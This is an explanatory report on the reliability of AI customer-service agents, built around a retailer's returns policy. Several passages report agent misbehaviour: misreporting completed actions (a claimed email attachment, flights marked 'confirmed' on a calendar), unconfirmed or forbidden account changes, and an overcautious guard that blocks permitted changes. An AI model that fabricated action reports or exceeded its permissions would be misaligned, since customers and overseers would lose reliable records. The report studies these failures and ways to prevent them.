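An outdated page makes an agent less accurate even when the agent also has the current one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested models on questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Each prompt included dated passages, the current date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. With one current passage and six irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it answered 80% correctly and 16% wrongly.

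Making the search favour newer documents cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document from 87% to 70%.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when the model receives only the outdated document. They collected 317 recommendations and rules from medicine, law, software and online platform policies that official sources had since reversed. To isolate the document's effect, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any documents. In one comparison, with about 50 questions per model, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

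That instruction is close to the standard grounding prompt, "Answer only from these passages", so the usual protection against invented answers may make outdated pages more dangerous. A stronger model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The retailer is in a worse position because a model that has never seen its policy has no correct answer to compare with the old FAQ.

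Ahmed and colleagues also found that models are better at recognising an expired rule when the text states when it stopped applying. They asked models about 50 rules with known end dates, twice for each rule, as if before and after its end date. Giving the models only the dates changed their answers modestly. When the text also stated when the rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For the retailer, this suggests that "Applies to purchases before 1 March" is a much better label than "Last updated in 2024".

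### Finding contradictions

Few companies know where their documents disagree. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. By this definition, the 14-day limit for headphones contradicts "30 days for everything", because no answer about returning them on day 20 satisfies both. It doesn't contradict the general 30-day rule if the returns page presents it as an exception.

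Checking clauses against each other by hand quickly becomes impractical, because n clauses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 1,755 clauses in one local government's staff policies form about 1.5 million pairs. If the retailer's 400 help pages contain ten rules each, those 4,000 rules form about 8 million pairs.

Sami and colleagues narrow these down in stages. For each clause, a model writes a sentence explaining what the clause covers and makes up a clause that would contradict it. Software then looks for real clauses that resemble both the original and the made-up one. In the local government's policies, this left about 31,000 pairs. A small model screened these and kept 490, and a stronger model then judged each pair, with the five clauses before and after each clause for context.

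The researchers had planted 100 contradictions in those policies. GPT-5.1 found 76 of them and raised 5 false alarms, not counting extra pairs that involved the planted clauses. Without the surrounding text, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because it lacked the context showing that one clause was an exception to the other. When other models were given a whole document and asked for its contradictions, more than 86% of what they flagged was wrong.

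The retailer's FAQ would be a difficult case for this system because the FAQ contradicts a different page. In the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. Still, the system found five genuine contradictions that nobody had planted, three of them in a university's regulations. One university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another requires a different form.

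A company can also check each new page for conflicts. The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a new document with similar stored ones at upload and asks the user to resolve any conflict. Such a check could have shown the employee the FAQ on 1 March. Without it, the agent has to notice the conflict while answering a customer, and the best model in the *EnterpriseRAG* test recognized only 44% of conflicts at that stage.

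It is hard to tell how common such conflicts are in business. As *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, collections of real company documents that contain conflicts are proprietary, so researchers mostly have to write the conflicts themselves.

### Training the facts into the model

The retailer could fine-tune a model on its documents instead of supplying them with each question. It would turn its policies into a few thousand questions and answers, then train the model further until it was highly likely to produce those answers.

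Retrieval puts the 14-day rule in the prompt, and the harness can link to its source. If the company fine-tunes the model on the rule instead, the rule is spread across the model's parameters, so the model has no page to cite and every policy change requires more training.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage what the model already knows. The best-known evidence comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They repeatedly asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions whose answers weren't in the training set.

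The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and got more of the other questions wrong. A model trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

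Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model had learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it had learned. Learning new facts therefore hurt about as much as learning familiar ones helped.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model declined about four in ten test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, however long the training lasted. When the training set kept the real answers, the model answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with longer training.

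The finding came from one model and one kind of short question, but later work supports it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found the same effect in longer answers and with the data developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it in open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned new facts, but didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts.

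Kaplan and colleagues also avoided most of the damage by using self-distillation, which penalizes the model during training when its output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy saved early on. The model still learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), adding a few known facts late in training also helps.

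The cause seems to be interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that made-up places were in real countries. With a million names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With a million random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", it fell by 4 at most. In their account, the model represents each name as a vector, and learning a fact about a new name shifts the answer for an old name in proportion to

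k_new · k_old

where k_new and k_old are the two vectors. Similar names have similar vectors, so the shift is large. A retailer's product names also resemble one another, so training on this year's headphones could plausibly disturb what a model knows about last year's, though nobody has tested this.

Fine-tuning on company facts does not have to cause hallucination, but it requires care, and staff cannot correct a fine-tuned model as easily as they can correct a page. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching tone, format and habits such as asking for an order number. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the model's attention layers, the model learned the required answer format and kept almost all of the old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones.

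### Formal structures

Besides correcting documents, some companies build an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. The retailer's ontology could record that headphones are audio equipment, that audio equipment is a kind of electronics, and that electronics have a 14-day limit. Software could then work out the limit for headphones even if no page mentions them.

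Luong Tuan (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested whether this improves answers. The experiment used 50 tasks from five fields: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. An agent attempted each task three times under four conditions, which makes 600 runs. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| What the agent received | Mean score |
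|---|---|
| No domain material | 0.58 |
| Plain text from the documents behind the ontology | 0.83 |
| The ontology | 0.77 |
| The ontology, plus a model that judged the answer's quality | 0.80 |

Domain material clearly helped, but presenting it as a formal ontology instead of plain text made no statistically significant difference on any of the four measures.

The ontology helped most on subjects the model knew least about, raising scores by 0.28 to 0.29 in the two Vietnamese fields, compared with an average of 0.12 in the other three. On some familiar topics, it lowered scores. In a task on PCI-DSS, the security standard for card payments, the agent scored 1.00 with no material or with plain text, but 0.42 with the ontology. Pysklo and colleagues similarly found that documentation was most useful when it contained information the models hadn't already learned.

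The experiment has several weaknesses. The answer key came from the same documents as the ontology, so an agent without them lost points for not knowing figures it had never seen. That is a fair test for private facts, but it favours agents given either kind of material. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and graded the answers, and no human expert checked the grades. Luong Tuan is affiliated with the platform tested. Despite the word "constrained" in the paper's title, the ontology only added text to the prompt. No software checked the answers against it, so the experiment does not show whether an ontology that can block wrong answers would do better.

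### Curation after launch

A company can't anticipate every question, so some curation has to wait until people use the agent. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a way to do this without exposing customers to the agent's mistakes. For 43 days, an agent at Amazon drafted answers to support requests about a service for running A/B tests, while engineers remained responsible for resolving the requests. Other agents compared the drafts with the engineers' answers, recorded what the documentation lacked and drafted new text, which a person had to approve.

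In one case, a user's analysis job had disappeared, and the agent suggested plausible explanations that were all wrong. The engineer knew that a scheduled update had reset the machine and that the restarted job had an undocumented time limit.

The system handled 499 requests and found 92 gaps in the documentation. Over 90% of these gaps were missing information rather than outdated or contradictory pages. That proportion may be unusual, since the service already had well-structured documentation, but it shows that staff can know a lot that a search can't find because it isn't in the documentation.

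Filling the gaps improved the answers. The agent answered 35 of the requests again with the new documentation, and a panel of models preferred the new answer 71.4% of the time. A blinded human check gave a similar result. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The test reused the requests that had revealed the gaps, so it doesn't show whether answers to new questions improved. The agent drafted each correction in under five minutes, but Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing them.

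An agent can also keep its own notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents a memory outside the model and kept the model's parameters frozen. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. They tested the agents on the 97 tasks of τ-Banking, with four attempts at each, and let every agent search the bank's documents. The table gives the average success rate over the four attempts.

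| Feedback after each attempt | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| The same, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

This is encouraging for requests that recur, but the agents had already seen the correct actions for the tasks they were repeating. Their first attempts are better evidence of whether lessons help with new tasks. By late in the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents did little better than those without memory (9 tasks against 6 for Mistral Large, and 26 against 22 for Claude Sonnet 5). Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from the others don't help much.

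The feedback was also always correct. In deployment, a retail customer who believes a wrong answer about returns may report that the agent solved her problem, and the agent would then save the wrong rule. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

Some curation can therefore happen after deployment, as long as someone who knows the right answer supplies the corrections. It is safer to start with staff checking the drafts, as Amazon did, than to let customers find the gaps. But the retailer could have found the old FAQ before the first customer wrote in.

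### The case for relying on better general models

Opponents of all this preparation argue that better models keep making it unnecessary, and several of these studies support them. Sami and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-5.1 with DeBERTa-v3, a model trained specifically to recognize contradictions. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.77 on the local government's policies, and DeBERTa-v3 had 0.61. The F1 score combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flagged pairs that really contradict each other.

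Detailed guidance also helped less as models improved. Special instructions for each type of contradiction raised the score of the small Llama 3.2 3B from 0.11 to 0.53, but GPT-5.1 fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82. In the banking tasks, switching to a stronger model helped more than teaching the weaker one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 24.8% with no memory, while Mistral Large scored 17.0% with a memory full of corrections.

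Agents that search well may make other preparation unnecessary. If an agent opens the whole returns page, nobody needs to split that page carefully into passages. If it also finds the FAQ, it could compare the two and search again. The best score on τ-Banking doubled in nine months, probably without anyone rewriting the bank's documents. A company that spends a year training its own model or perfecting its search could find that the next general model does better without either.

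This is a strong argument against training a specialised model, at least for a company that can use the best general ones. A company that has to run a small model on its own computers has more reason to adapt it. The argument is much weaker against curating documents. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 percentage points from corrections and Mistral Large 10.6, so the stronger model benefited more from being told the bank's rules. The larger models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were also better at using a clear end date once somebody had written it down.

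A better search also cannot find a rule that the staff know but nobody has written down. A very good agent might notice that the returns page and the FAQ disagree and ask which limit applies to headphones bought on 25 February, but the retailer would still have to decide.

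## Checks, abstention and fixed rules around the model

The agent can misstate the retailer's returns policy even after the retailer has settled it and written it down. The harness can check replies and tool calls for errors before they reach the customer or the order database.

### Checking each claim against its source

Suppose the agent drafts this reply: "Yes, you can return your headphones. Electronics have a 30-day limit, and we'll email you a prepaid label." A claim checker, usually a second language model, splits the draft into claims and compares each with the documents and records the agent received.

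| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for electronics is 30 days. | The returns page gives 14 days. | Contradicted |
| The customer can return the headphones. | She bought them 20 days ago. | Contradicted |
| The shop will email a prepaid label. | No page mentions labels. | Not mentioned |

One bad claim is enough to fail the reply. The harness can then have the model rewrite it, or pass the case to staff.

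Ordinary code can check some claims without a second model. Răduță and colleagues describe a way to check figures that a model has copied from a document. The code searches the document for the exact figure or a close match, checks that it is near the right label, such as "Total Due:", and tests whether the line items add up to the total. If the model turns €1,234.56 into €1,243.56, the search fails, even though the wrong figure looks as plausible as the right one.

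Neither method would catch a reply that repeats an out-of-date page.

### What a checker lets through

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 conversations, and 2% of them contain a false statement. A checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a false statement | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Fine | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |

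The checker cuts false replies from 2% to about 0.2% of those customers receive. But 4,900 of the 6,700 replies it flagged, or 73%, were accurate.

Whether the checker is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the retailer's earlier figures, a false reply costs $45 and a good automatic reply saves $5 of staff time. The checker then prevents $81,000 of losses and adds $24,500 of staff work, so it pays for itself if it costs less than $56,500 to run.

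A small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect because good replies outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point blocks another 980 good replies, while raising the catch rate by one point stops only 20 more false ones. For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a checker, since one that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate here.

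### How accurate current detectors are

Detectors that have been tested do worse than the one in this example. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several on answers that models had written from supplied documents. On TRIVIA+, the paper's own dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. Its overall accuracy was 75%. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful answers.

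At those rates, the retailer's checker would stop 1,640 false replies and block about 28,400 good ones. It would prevent about $74,000 of losses and create $142,000 of staff work, so the retailer would be better off without it unless a false reply cost more than about $87.

A retailer could probably do better than this. The judge is a model from 2024, and Chen and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. On RAGTruth, an older collection with shorter documents, the same judge's false-alarm rate works out at about 20%. Length also made a clear difference within TRIVIA+, where every detector did worse on documents of more than 5,000 characters.

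A detector's performance also depends on how the errors were produced. One small model, fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, had an F1 score of 0.996 on a dataset whose false answers a model had produced on request. On errors that models had made unprompted, it scored 0.66 to 0.67. A vendor's demonstration with planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well its checker will work in use.

Newer models have been more accurate on an easier task. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries of news articles for hallucinations and matched the existing human labels 86% to 89% of the time. But a checker that never flagged anything would have scored 82% on the larger collection, where 18% of the summaries had hallucination labels.

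Some of the models' apparent mistakes were labeling errors. When both models disagreed with a label, human reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. They also agreed with each other on only 83% to 88% of the disputed cases, so part of the problem is that people sometimes disagree about what counts as unsupported.

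*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.823 for its detector on six hallucination tests. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen bad answer than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. In one false alarm, the detector gave a fairly high risk score to a reply that mentioned a false detail only to retract it.

### Repeated answers and thresholds

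When there is no document to check against, the harness can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, explain how to measure the disagreement. The software groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If four answers out of five give a limit of 14 days and one gives 30, H is about 0.50. If all five agree, H is zero.

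A model can repeat the same wrong answer. A raw model that has learned that shops usually allow 30 days may give that answer five times out of five, even for a shop with a different limit. Disagreement between answers can also be harmless. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a method that compares an answer with three others caught 92% of the unfaithful answers in RAGTruth, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 73% of the faithful ones.

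Whatever the signal, the company has to choose a threshold below which the agent abstains, such as the retailer's 0.9 for refunds. The threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 75% of the time. All of those answers would pass a threshold of 0.9, including the 25% that are wrong.

A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen using cases with known answers. In the example, dividing by 1.5 lowers the confidence to 78%. The agent would then withhold all of these answers, including the three-quarters that are right, because the correction gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

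### Checking tool calls

Tool calls have a fixed format, so code can check them more strictly than it can check sentences. Before a refund for order 5512 goes through, the harness can confirm that the order exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on simulated retail, airline and telecom support. They turned the parts of each policy that software can enforce into 45 rules written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The system blocks a tool call if it breaks a rule or if the information needed to apply a rule is missing. It takes its facts from the database, so a message saying that the customer has agreed doesn't count. The customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

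Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks. They carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records without the system, and none with it. Over two sets of runs with the system, it blocked 1,702 calls, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed. Many of the others were malformed or repeated, so the total isn't a count of harms prevented.

The rules also interfered with some legitimate work. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without the system and 68.9% when it blocked calls without explanation. When it also showed the agent which rule the call had failed, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the system. The largest model's completion rate still fell from 77.7% to 71.2%, although it attempted each task only once under each condition, so chance may explain part of the drop.

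Sankar and colleagues prove that the system enforces the rules as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy, and it doesn't cover what the agent writes to the customer. The agent could still say that a refund is on its way after the system has blocked it.

### Confirming that an action happened

To prevent such a message, the harness can reread the order after the refund call and send "I have refunded $80" only if the record shows an $80 refund.

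*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simple rule to find false reports in logs. It marks a run as fabricated if the final answer asserts a result from a tool but no tool returned anything. This rule misses cases in which a tool ran but did something other than what the agent reported. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent sent a new employee a welcome email saying that the handbook was attached, but had called the email tool without an attachment.

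In another run from the same study, an agent reported booking two flights, without evidence that the booking had gone through. It then added both flights to a real calendar as "confirmed", with a reservation number. Anyone who checked the calendar would have seen what looked like independent evidence of the booking. The check therefore has to use the airline's record, or the payment system in the retailer's case, not the agent's notes.

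Sometimes a refund request times out and nobody knows whether it went through. *LEANGUARD* treats such an action as possibly complete and doesn't automatically retry it, which avoids paying the customer twice. The honest reply to the customer is that staff will check.

### Letting code make the decision

The retailer can also take the decision about returns away from the model. Its rule is exact:

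a return is allowed if today − purchase date ≤ limit(category, purchase date)

For the headphones, the work would divide like this:

1. The model reads the message and identifies the item that the customer wants to return.
2. Code looks up her order and finds the purchase date and the category, electronics.
3. Code finds the limit that applied on that date, 14 days, and compares it with the 20 days that have passed.
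4. Code returns "not allowed", and the model explains the decision to the customer.
5. The refund tool runs the same test, so it refuses even if the model writes "yes".

If the retailer honours the old limit, the same code also gives the right answer for headphones bought on 25 February, because it looks up the limit for that date and finds 30 days. It never miscounts, and it gives the same answer for the same order every time. The model can still pick the wrong item or garble the explanation, and an employee may have filed the headphones under the wrong category. A rule that calls for judgement, such as one against unreasonable wear, can't be written as a formula like this.

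### JourneyBench and step-by-step guidance

Code can control a longer procedure by showing the model one step at a time. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond IVR* with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. A language model drafted the procedures as flowcharts, and the researchers kept only those that five contact-centre workers unanimously approved.

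One version of each agent had the whole procedure in its prompt and access to every tool. The other received only the current step and the tools for that step, and code chose the next step based on the result. GPT-4o played the customer. In some conversations, a tool failed or the customer lacked a necessary detail, and the agent had to stop at the right point.

The scoring was strict. A missing, extra or misplaced tool call reduced the conversation's score to zero. Otherwise, the score was the share of details in the calls, such as account numbers, that were correct. GPT-4o scored as follows:

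| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| Average across the three fields | 0.564 | 0.717 |

The step-by-step version did better only when something went wrong, because code kept the agent from moving on. With this guidance, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649, higher than GPT-4o without it.

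Step-by-step guidance reduced invented details but didn't eliminate them. For example, an agent might replace a customer's credit score of 720 with 700, the sample value in the tool's description. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent told the customer the truth. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs step-by-step agents in its clients' contact centres.

The models in that study are old, but *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found something similar with GPT 5.4. Before each reply, a second copy of the model tracked each request's position in a flowchart and gave the agent its next step. The chance of completing a task in all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on average. Most of the gain came from telecom support (0.19 to 0.61), where the order of the steps matters most, while the change in retail was negligible.

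Putting the same flowchart in the agent's own prompt, without the second model, was unreliable. On a smaller set of retail tasks, it lowered the score from 0.575 to 0.350. A long, detailed prompt is therefore a weak substitute for a mechanism that tracks the steps.

Kang and colleagues also compared several guards on airline tasks. One of them, from *PolicyGuard* (2026), is a second model that reviews each call that would change a customer's account and either passes it or sends back a correction. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

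| Guard | Requests the agent should refuse | Changes the agent should make |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 43% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 97% | 21% |
| *PolicyGuard* | 100% | 44% |
| *PolicyGuide* | 98% | 59% |

ToolGuard prevented most forbidden changes but halved the share of permitted ones that went through. A company that counted only violations would have thought it a success. The much smaller losses in *LEANGUARD* suggest that fixed code doesn't have to be this restrictive, although the two studies used different agents.

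Salesforce argues for many kinds of controls, which it sells as part of its platform, but not specifically for fixed rules. One of these controls scans replies for toxic language, but it would not catch a polite reply containing an invented returns policy. Salesforce also reports that its agent resolved 70% of an accounting firm's tax-season chats without an appointment, case or call, but this figure does not measure how many of the answers were right.

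### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

Răduță and colleagues combine many of these safeguards in an architecture called HALO. It has six layers: approved documents, limits on what the agent can do, several checks on each output, abstention, a complete log and monitoring after launch. They use "zero hallucination" to mean a commitment that the whole system should catch the model's errors before they do harm, not a claim that the model never errs.

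This aim is sensible, but its name is misleading. According to the paper's conclusion, a hallucination "cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". But according to its limitations section, "a residual escape rate remains", which means that errors that escape every check still reach the user unseen and unflagged.

Layering checks helps because their miss rates multiply when their misses are independent. If two such checks each miss 10% of false replies, only 1% get past both. In the earlier example, that would be 20 false replies instead of 200. But if the second check misses exactly the same replies as the first, all 200 still get through. Adding checks also blocks more good replies. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of good replies would together block 9.75% of them, or 9,555 in that example.

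Răduță and colleagues tested two of the checks on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. Their source-matching code had an AUROC of 0.640, while two language models used as judges each scored about 0.845. Averaging the code's score with either judge's did slightly worse than using the judge alone. When the system used the matching code to withhold half of the responses, the share containing hallucinations fell from 34.9% of all responses to 24.0% of those it kept.

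Răduță and colleagues recommend the matching code mainly for structured data, where its F1 score was 0.776. But the published figures imply that about 64% of the structured-data responses contained a hallucination, so flagging every response would have scored slightly higher. They acknowledge that the tests don't show what rate the full system would achieve.

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, recommend many of the same safeguards but say that hallucinations "cannot be completely eliminated". Their wording is more useful to a company because it prompts the company to ask how many errors get through and what they cost.

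"By construction" does fit one narrow case. If code decides whether the customer can return her headphones and a fixed template states the decision, the model cannot invent the limit. But the reply sounds the same to everyone and ignores whatever else she asked.

### Passing the case to a person

When a check fails, the case often goes to a member of staff. Staff can also approve risky actions in advance. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) waits for explicit approval before making sensitive tool calls, such as changes to a database. The reviewer needs to see the customer's question, the order record and the reason for the pause, because the agent's summary may contain the error.

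Agents and their checkers also misjudge when to transfer a customer. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failures and attributed ten to the checker transferring the customer too early and eight to the agent not making a transfer when it should have.

These measures add time and cost. With *PolicyGuide*, the average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35, and the second model added $0.34 to its cost. In the example of 100,000 conversations, staff would have to read 6,700 flagged replies while those customers wait. At two minutes each, that is 223 hours of work.

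Reviewers may also stop looking closely. Almost three-quarters of the replies in their queue are fine, so a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right and will finish sooner. If reviewers approved half of the 1,800 false replies that the checker caught, 900 would reach customers, along with the 200 it missed. Even the trained annotators who labelled TRIVIA+ were individually right only about 77% of the time. The retailer can test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to the queue.

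## What "unsafe for production" means and how to test it

Some false replies will reach the retailer's customers no matter what checks surround the model. Whether that makes the agent unsafe depends on what the company uses it for. An agent that is wrong once in fifty conversations might be acceptable for questions about opening hours but unacceptable for loan decisions.

### What an error does

A company needs to know how often the agent makes errors, how much harm each one does, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

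| | Opening hours | Loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | A wasted trip | The applicant loses a house, or the lender loses its money |
| Chance of catching it | High, because the customer finds the door locked | Low, because a refused applicant never gets to show that she would have repaid |
| Undoing it | An apology and a corrected answer | Often impossible once another buyer has the house |

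Catching errors lowers their average cost. Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer $100 if nobody notices it and $10 if staff stop it the same day. If staff stop 60% of wrong refunds the same day and nobody notices the rest, the average loss is 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $100 = $46.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a similar idea from aviation and nuclear engineering. They define an agent's safety score as

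1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does)

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with low severity scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with the highest severity. The second agent might be the one that deletes customers' accounts. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit.

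### A threshold in dollars

Suppose a member of staff answers a question for $5 and never makes a mistake, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. If e is the agent's error rate and L is the average loss from an error, automation pays when

e × L < $5

The agent can be wrong up to 10% of the time if each error loses $50, but only 0.1% of the time if each error loses $5,000. The 10% limit matches the retailer's earlier confidence target of 0.9, because the $50 loss minus the $5 of staff time saved is the $45 net cost used there.

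The answer depends heavily on what the company counts as a loss. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $10, the shop breaks even with half of its answers wrong. No shop would accept that, so the $10 must omit some losses, such as customers who stop trusting the chat. If L covers only the company's own costs, an agent can pass the test while customers bear most of the damage.

An average can also hide rare, expensive errors. A $50 average could mean that every error costs $50, or that 999 errors cost nothing and the thousandth costs $50,000. A refund limit enforced by code would rule out a refund error that large.

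### When staff make mistakes too

Staff also misread policies and refund the wrong orders. If they are wrong at a rate h and cost c per answer, and the agent costs a per answer to run, automation pays when

e < h + (c − a)/L

The table assumes a staff cost of $5 and no running cost for the agent. The 2% is only an example.

| Loss per error | Highest acceptable error rate if staff never err | If staff err 2% of the time |
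|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 12% |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

When mistakes are expensive, the result depends largely on the staff's error rate, which hardly matters when mistakes are cheap. A lender that compares its agent with a perfect employee might reject an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers.

The retailer therefore needs to measure its own staff's error rate. A supervisor could check a random sample of replies for errors without knowing whether a person or the agent wrote them. Another company's error rate would be a poor substitute, since it would reflect different policies, training and customers.

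An agent can still be riskier than an employee with the same error rate. An employee who misreads the returns page misinforms the customers she serves, and her colleagues may notice, but an agent may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

### CRMArena-Pro

The best-known evidence that general agents aren't ready for business comes from Salesforce. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two simulated companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, with 83,670 made-up records. They then gave nine models 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation, such as routing a support case or spotting an invalid product combination in a quote. In half the experiments, another model played a user who revealed the necessary details gradually.

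For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, success fell from 54% in single exchanges to 35% in longer conversations at the simulated company that sold to businesses, and from 58% to 30% at the one that sold to consumers. The usual summary, a fall from 58% to 35%, mixes figures from the two companies. It therefore understates the drop at the consumer company, which is more like the retailer.

In single exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83% to 90% of the tasks that required following a set workflow, but only 41% to 42% of those that involved checking compliance with a policy.

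Salesforce describes these agents as lacking context from company data, but they could query the company's records and search its knowledge articles, so this was not a test of raw deployment. Salesforce also writes that agents failed to gather the necessary information in "nearly half of our test cases (9 out of 20)". According to Huang and colleagues, those 20 cases were a sample of conversations that had already failed. Given the model's failure rate, that is about three in ten of all conversations, though the sample was tiny.

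The agents almost never refused requests for confidential information, such as another customer's order details. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 0.4% to 24% in single exchanges, but lowered its score on customer-facing tasks from 39% to 33%. A harness that let the agent read only the current customer's records would protect other customers' orders more reliably than the added instruction.

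### Results since then

CRMArena-Pro tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer tests use different tasks, so their scores can't show whether its trend has continued, but scores on some of these tests have risen quickly.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span several of 47 simulated applications. For example, an agent may have to find a routing policy in an inbox, choose between customers with similar names and notify the right team. The best model in April, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. In late November, the top score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* was 56.3%. Corrections to the benchmark may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. The best score on customer support tasks was 46%.

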